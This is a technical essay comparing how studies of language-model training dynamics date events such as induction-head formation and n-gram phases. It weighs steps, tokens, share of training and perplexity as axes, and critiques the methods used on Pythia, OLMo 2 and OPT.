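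The rule used to date the rise could make this test unreliable. Aoyama and Wilcox's threshold dated Pythia's induction heads to about step 950, more than twice the step at which the law predicts the rise will start. A threshold date also depends on how steep the rise is, not just when it starts. In the controlled runs, the score rose more steeply with longer contexts, while batch size had no clear effect on the slope. Pythia and OLMo 2 differ in context length, so the same threshold could add a different delay in each. Fitting connected line segments would separate the start of the rise from its steepness, but He and colleagues' list includes only one OLMo 2 7B checkpoint from before the predicted rise, and one point cannot determine the slope of the flat segment. It would be safer to plot the raw scores and check only whether they have risen by step 600.

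Batch size alone could explain the predicted reversal only if the critical batch size were about 4.9 million tokens. The loss-based estimate for an onset at 2 billion tokens was 1.9 million, and the controlled induction-head runs gave about 55,000, so this explanation is implausible. Under the law, the whole difference comes from context size, because both models have 1,024 sequences in each batch.

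Warmup could also remove the reversal. At step 391, Pythia's learning rate is 27 percent of its peak, and Pythia has taken the equivalent of about 53 steps at the peak rate. If OLMo 2 7B warmed up over 2,000 steps, and the longer context reduces the required number of peak-sized steps by the same 35 percent, its onset would come at about step 373, or 1.56 billion tokens. Its lead would shrink from 137 steps to 18. In the GPT-2 runs behind the law, warmup ended after 10 million tokens, before any measured onset, so those runs provide no information about onsets during warmup. The six Pythia models in the fit do, but they all come from one family.

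The prediction for OLMo 2 7B is an extrapolation in several other ways. Its batches are twice as large as the largest in the fit, its context is twice as long, and its training text and learning rate differ. Aoyama and colleagues also expect vocabulary size to affect the onset, and OLMo 2's vocabulary is about twice the size of Pythia's. If each OLMo 2 token covers more text as a result, Pythia's lead would be larger in bytes than in tokens.

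OLMo 2 1B is a better model to compare with Pythia. The two process the same number of tokens per step, so neither that number nor the choice of axis can explain a difference in timing. The law predicts that OLMo 2 1B is 16 percent earlier because its sequences are longer. That is well within the law's errors, which reached about 50 percent in the repeated runs, so a much larger difference would point to the text, the tokenizer or the learning rate. The comparison needs OLMo 2 1B checkpoints from before about step 500, so a researcher should first check which of these are public.

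### Families that are later on both axes

He and colleagues compared Pythia with OLMo 2 7B. To find when the readout (the output layer) reorganises most, they measured six kinds of change in its components between neighbouring checkpoints and looked for the window in which these changes coincided most strongly.

| | Pythia | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Window in steps | 512 to 1,600 | 9,000 to 28,000 |
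| Window in tokens | 1.1 to 3.4 billion | 38 to 117 billion |
| Share of training | 0.4 to 1.1 percent | 1 to 3 percent (first stage) |

OLMo 2 7B is later on both axes, by a factor of about 18 in steps and 35 in tokens. If batch size were the only difference, its window would begin between steps 256 and 512 (1.1 to 2.1 billion tokens), so batch size cannot explain the delay.

Warmup cannot explain it either. For the window to begin after the same number of peak-sized steps in both families, OLMo's warmup would have to last more than 400,000 steps, nearly half of the first training stage. A lower learning rate is also unlikely to be enough, because in the 31-million-parameter runs, dividing the readout's learning rate by four only doubled the step at which the readout changed fastest.

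The two windows may not mark the same event, though, which is worth checking before looking for another cause. He and colleagues tested each window by shifting the six measures in time independently, which removes any real alignment in their timing. For OLMo 2 7B, the shifted data reached the observed score about one time in eight (p = 0.12), so its window may be due to chance. The p-values were 0.005 for both Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, and 0.04 for Pythia-6.9B.

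Pythia-6.9B is the closest of these to OLMo 2 7B in size, but its window is the least stable. He et al. repeated the search 400 times with random resamples of the readout's components. The search selected the window starting at step 512 in 222 resamples, and steps 9,000 to 28,000, the same window found for OLMo 2 7B, in another 134. A different sample of components could therefore eliminate the apparent 18-fold delay in steps between these two models. The early window has better support in the smaller Pythia models, and the search selected it in 20 of the 21 Pythia analyses with different settings.

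The windows also differ from the onset intervals in the first stage of the procedure. He and colleagues fixed the windows' width in advance, so that each ends at about 3.2 times its starting step, and allowed them to start only at checkpoints. The window from step 512 to step 1,600 therefore does not show that the change was absent at step 512 and complete at step 1,600. For OLMo 2 7B, the search could try windows starting at steps 150 and 600 but none in between, where a window shifted only by batch size would start. OLMo's readout also grows gradually through most of training, so there may be no short period of reorganisation whose timing could be measured.

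A second comparison in the same study depends more on the axis. He et al. classify components as early-decaying, persistent or late-emerging, and set the boundaries between early and late on a logarithmic scale of each model's own steps. "Early" ends at about step 62 in Pythia and step 3,197 in OLMo 2 7B, and "late" begins at about steps 2,243 and 43,807. At 10 billion tokens, Pythia is already in its late period while OLMo 2 7B is still in its early one. The finding that most OLMo components emerge late accurately describes OLMo, but the percentages in each class are not comparable between the two families. He et al. warn that OLMo 2 also differs from Pythia in architecture, tokenizer, data, optimizer and schedule, and they treat it as a check on the general pattern. They chose it partly because its checkpoints share many step numbers with Pythia's, although each step represents twice as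 many tokens in OLMo 2.

In their study of n-gram phases, Michaelov and colleagues found that models trained on OpenWebText, including Open-GPT2 and their own Parc models, generally entered each phase after fewer steps than Pythia. These models were trained with a quarter of Pythia's tokens per step, so their lead is even larger in tokens. They conclude that tokens explain the timing no better than steps, and they report the phases in steps.

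They predicted each model's word probabilities from three simple measures: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. The table shows approximately when these measures began to explain at least half of the variation in those probabilities.

| Models | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | Between 128 and 256 | 268 to 537 million |
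| Pythia 31M | Between 64 and 128 | 134 to 268 million |
| Larger Pythia models | By 64 | By 134 million |
| Open-GPT2 and Parc | By 40 | By 21 million |

Open-GPT2 and Parc clearly precede the two smallest Pythia models on both axes, but those two Pythia models are also much smaller than Open-GPT2 and Parc. The table gives only an upper limit for the larger Pythia models, so the order in steps can't be determined from it. The evidence for an earlier start in general comes from the phases.

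Batch size alone would make the smaller-batch models reach the same point at a later step, or at best the same step, so it cannot explain their lead. Parc-Pythia also has the same architecture and tokenizer as Pythia-160M, which leaves the text, the context size and the learning-rate schedule as the main remaining explanations. The schedule may differ because Michaelov and colleagues copied the original settings where possible but trained for only 4,000 steps. If they kept Pythia's warmup of 1 percent of the run, it lasted 40 steps instead of 1,430. Parc-Pythia's learning rates, measured as fractions of the peak, would then add up to as much by step 11 as Pythia's do by step 64. If they kept the warmup at 1,430 steps, this explanation fails. Readers can check which warmup they used in their published training code.

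The training text may matter too. Michaelov and colleagues tested every model on sentences from FineWeb, another collection of web pages. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which also contains code and scientific papers, so after the same number of tokens it had seen less ordinary web prose than the other models.

Batch size is constant within each family, so the order in which a family's models enter these phases is the same on either axis. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but in Open-GPT2 the smaller model was earlier. Batch size cannot account for this disagreement. However, Open-GPT2 has only two sizes, and developers often choose a different peak learning rate for each size.

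### The order of events within each run

Most of the strongest results in these studies concern the order of events in training. For example, the models go through the n-gram phases in the same order, and replotting the results against tokens would not change that order.

The order of the three phases follows partly from their definition, because the influence of word frequency rises in the first phase and falls in the second, and it could not fall before it had risen. The more informative finding is that the influence of five-word sequences increases as that of single words declines, in three architectures and two collections of text.

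The order of events in a single run can still depend on how researchers measure them. In Pythia-6.9B, He and colleagues found that a classifier could tell from the internal states at step 512 whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between "is" and "are" was still no better than chance. The internal information comes before the behaviour on any axis. In another task, where the model had to work out which of two people received an object, a similar classifier scored 93 percent before training began, so an early date from that classifier would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

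In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that language models acquire skills in a stable sequence, with combined skills appearing after their components. To test this, they gave ten models from the OLMo 2, Olmo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families 91 short tasks, such as copying a word, forming a plural, or translating a word and then capitalising it. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold.

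For each of the 45 pairs of models, they ranked the tasks by date in each model and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order. With a threshold of 80 percent accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. This calculation uses only the order of tasks within each model, so dating the same checkpoints in steps instead of tokens would give the same correlations, even though tokens per step differ between families.

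Liu and colleagues chose checkpoints by token count, sampling up to the first trillion tokens of each run to keep the sampling consistent across families. They describe about 20 checkpoints per model, spaced roughly 20 billion tokens apart. These figures do not match for a trillion-token run, where 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would be 50 billion tokens apart. Pythia's runs end at 300 billion tokens, so 20 checkpoints there would be 15 billion apart.

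At either spacing, the study can date changes that take place over hundreds of billions of tokens, but it cannot separate events in the first few billion, such as the n-gram phases and the formation of induction heads. A skill that first passes the threshold at 100 billion tokens could have appeared at any point after 80 billion with the finer spacing, or after 50 billion with the coarser one. These intervals are too wide to compare absolute dates precisely between models, but may be narrow enough to rank skills that appear far apart.

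Wide intervals between checkpoints also affect the test of combined skills. Liu and colleagues count a combined task as consistent with their hypothesis if it appears no earlier than its components, so ties at the same checkpoint count too. Wider intervals produce more ties and make the hypothesis easier to satisfy. The combined task came no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, preceded one of them in 19, and preceded both in three. Reporting ties separately would show in how many of the 54 cases the combined task appeared after its components.

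The treatment of unlearned tasks could also affect the correlations. Liu and colleagues place all tasks that a model never learns together at the end of its ranking. Two models that fail at the same difficult tasks will therefore agree more closely, even if they learned the easier tasks in different orders. The cutoff determines which tasks belong in that group, and it depends on whether training is measured in steps or tokens. A trillion tokens is about 238,000 steps for OLMo 2 7B, at the assumed batch size, and about 477,000 for OLMo 2 1B. Stopping both models at the same step instead of the same token count would change which tasks count as unlearned. Limiting the correlation to tasks that both models eventually learned would avoid this problem.

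In this study, how onset is defined matters more than the axis. The correlations between models dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues defined a task's onset as the point where a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best accuracy. They suggest that a weak model can reach half of its low maximum early without being able to do the task. A claim about a common order therefore needs a stated threshold, but not a common axis.

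### Shares of training, compute and loss

The readout windows in Pythia and OLMo 2 7B are much closer when measured as shares of training than in steps or tokens. They still differ by a factor of about 2.7, but they overlap slightly, and He and colleagues describe the two fractions as similar. Share of training is a third axis that needs its own justification. The planned length of a run affects a model at step 1,000 only if the developer used that length to set the learning-rate schedule or the order of the data. Pythia's warmup is 1 percent of its run, which gives some reason to expect its early changes to scale with run length. But OLMo 2 7B would have needed an implausibly long warmup for warmup to explain its late window.

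A step's share of training is also ambiguous when a run stops early. He et al. trained their 31-million-parameter models on a schedule designed for 143,000 steps and stopped after 4,769. Step 1,024 is 0.7 percent of the way through the planned run but 21 percent of the way through the actual one.

For the OPT models, 10% of training is 30 billion tokens at every size, but 60,000 steps for the smallest model and 7,500 for the 13-billion-parameter model. So when Xia and colleagues selected predictions that had stopped improving "after 10% of training", they in effect matched the models by tokens.

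In most of their plots, Xia and colleagues put total computation or validation perplexity on the x-axis. They chose perplexity, the exponential of the loss, because it is closely tied to how researchers evaluate language models. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so for any one model the computation axis is the token axis on a different scale. Plotting against computation removes the differences in step counts, but a model with a larger batch will still appear less efficient if it needs more tokens to reach the same point. Batch sizes in OPT differ by up to a factor of eight, so part of any difference between two model sizes on this axis may come from the batch.

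Plotting an ability against perplexity shows whether it appears at the same overall quality of prediction in different models. If the ability follows the loss, this removes the effects of batch size and warmup on timing. Xia and colleagues found that the curves for different OPT sizes largely overlapped when plotted against perplexity, both for individual word predictions and for accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks. This supports the assumption behind the critical-batch-size formulas that an onset occurs at a particular loss. The support is indirect because model size and batch size changed together, and Xia and colleagues had no checkpoints early enough to see how induction heads form.

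They also found an exception when they combined the predictions of a small and a large model to generate text that the small model assigned a higher probability than the large one did. The text was grammatical but often made little sense. The 125-million-parameter model kept improving on it, whereas the 1.3-billion-parameter model improved at first and then got worse. These curves followed validation perplexity less closely, so models with the same loss can still behave differently on some kinds of text.

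To decide whether the perplexity of a prediction was rising or falling, they fitted a straight line against yet another axis, the position of each checkpoint in the list, which ignores the number of steps between checkpoints. This doesn't affect the direction of the line for a prediction that steadily improves. But some predictions first got worse and then better, and for those the direction can depend on where the checkpoints are dense. The proportions of rising and falling predictions in different OPT sizes are therefore less reliable than the overlap of the curves.

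Perplexity is harder to compare between model families, because a tokenizer that splits text more finely makes each token easier to predict. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text avoids this problem. Michaelov and colleagues measured Pythia, Open-GPT2 and the Parc models in bits per byte on seven collections of text. A researcher could plot the n-gram phases against those values without training any new models. If the phases occur at similar values across families, the earlier start of the OpenWebText models reflects faster overall progress. If they occur at different values, batch size and warmup are probably not the whole explanation.

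The choice of test text could bias this comparison towards the family trained on the most similar material, so it would be best to repeat the comparison on all seven collections. The formation of induction heads lowers the loss, so a plot of the prefix-matching score against the loss partly compares their formation with its own effect. It would reduce this overlap to measure the loss only on tokens near the start of each sequence, where induction heads have little earlier text to use.
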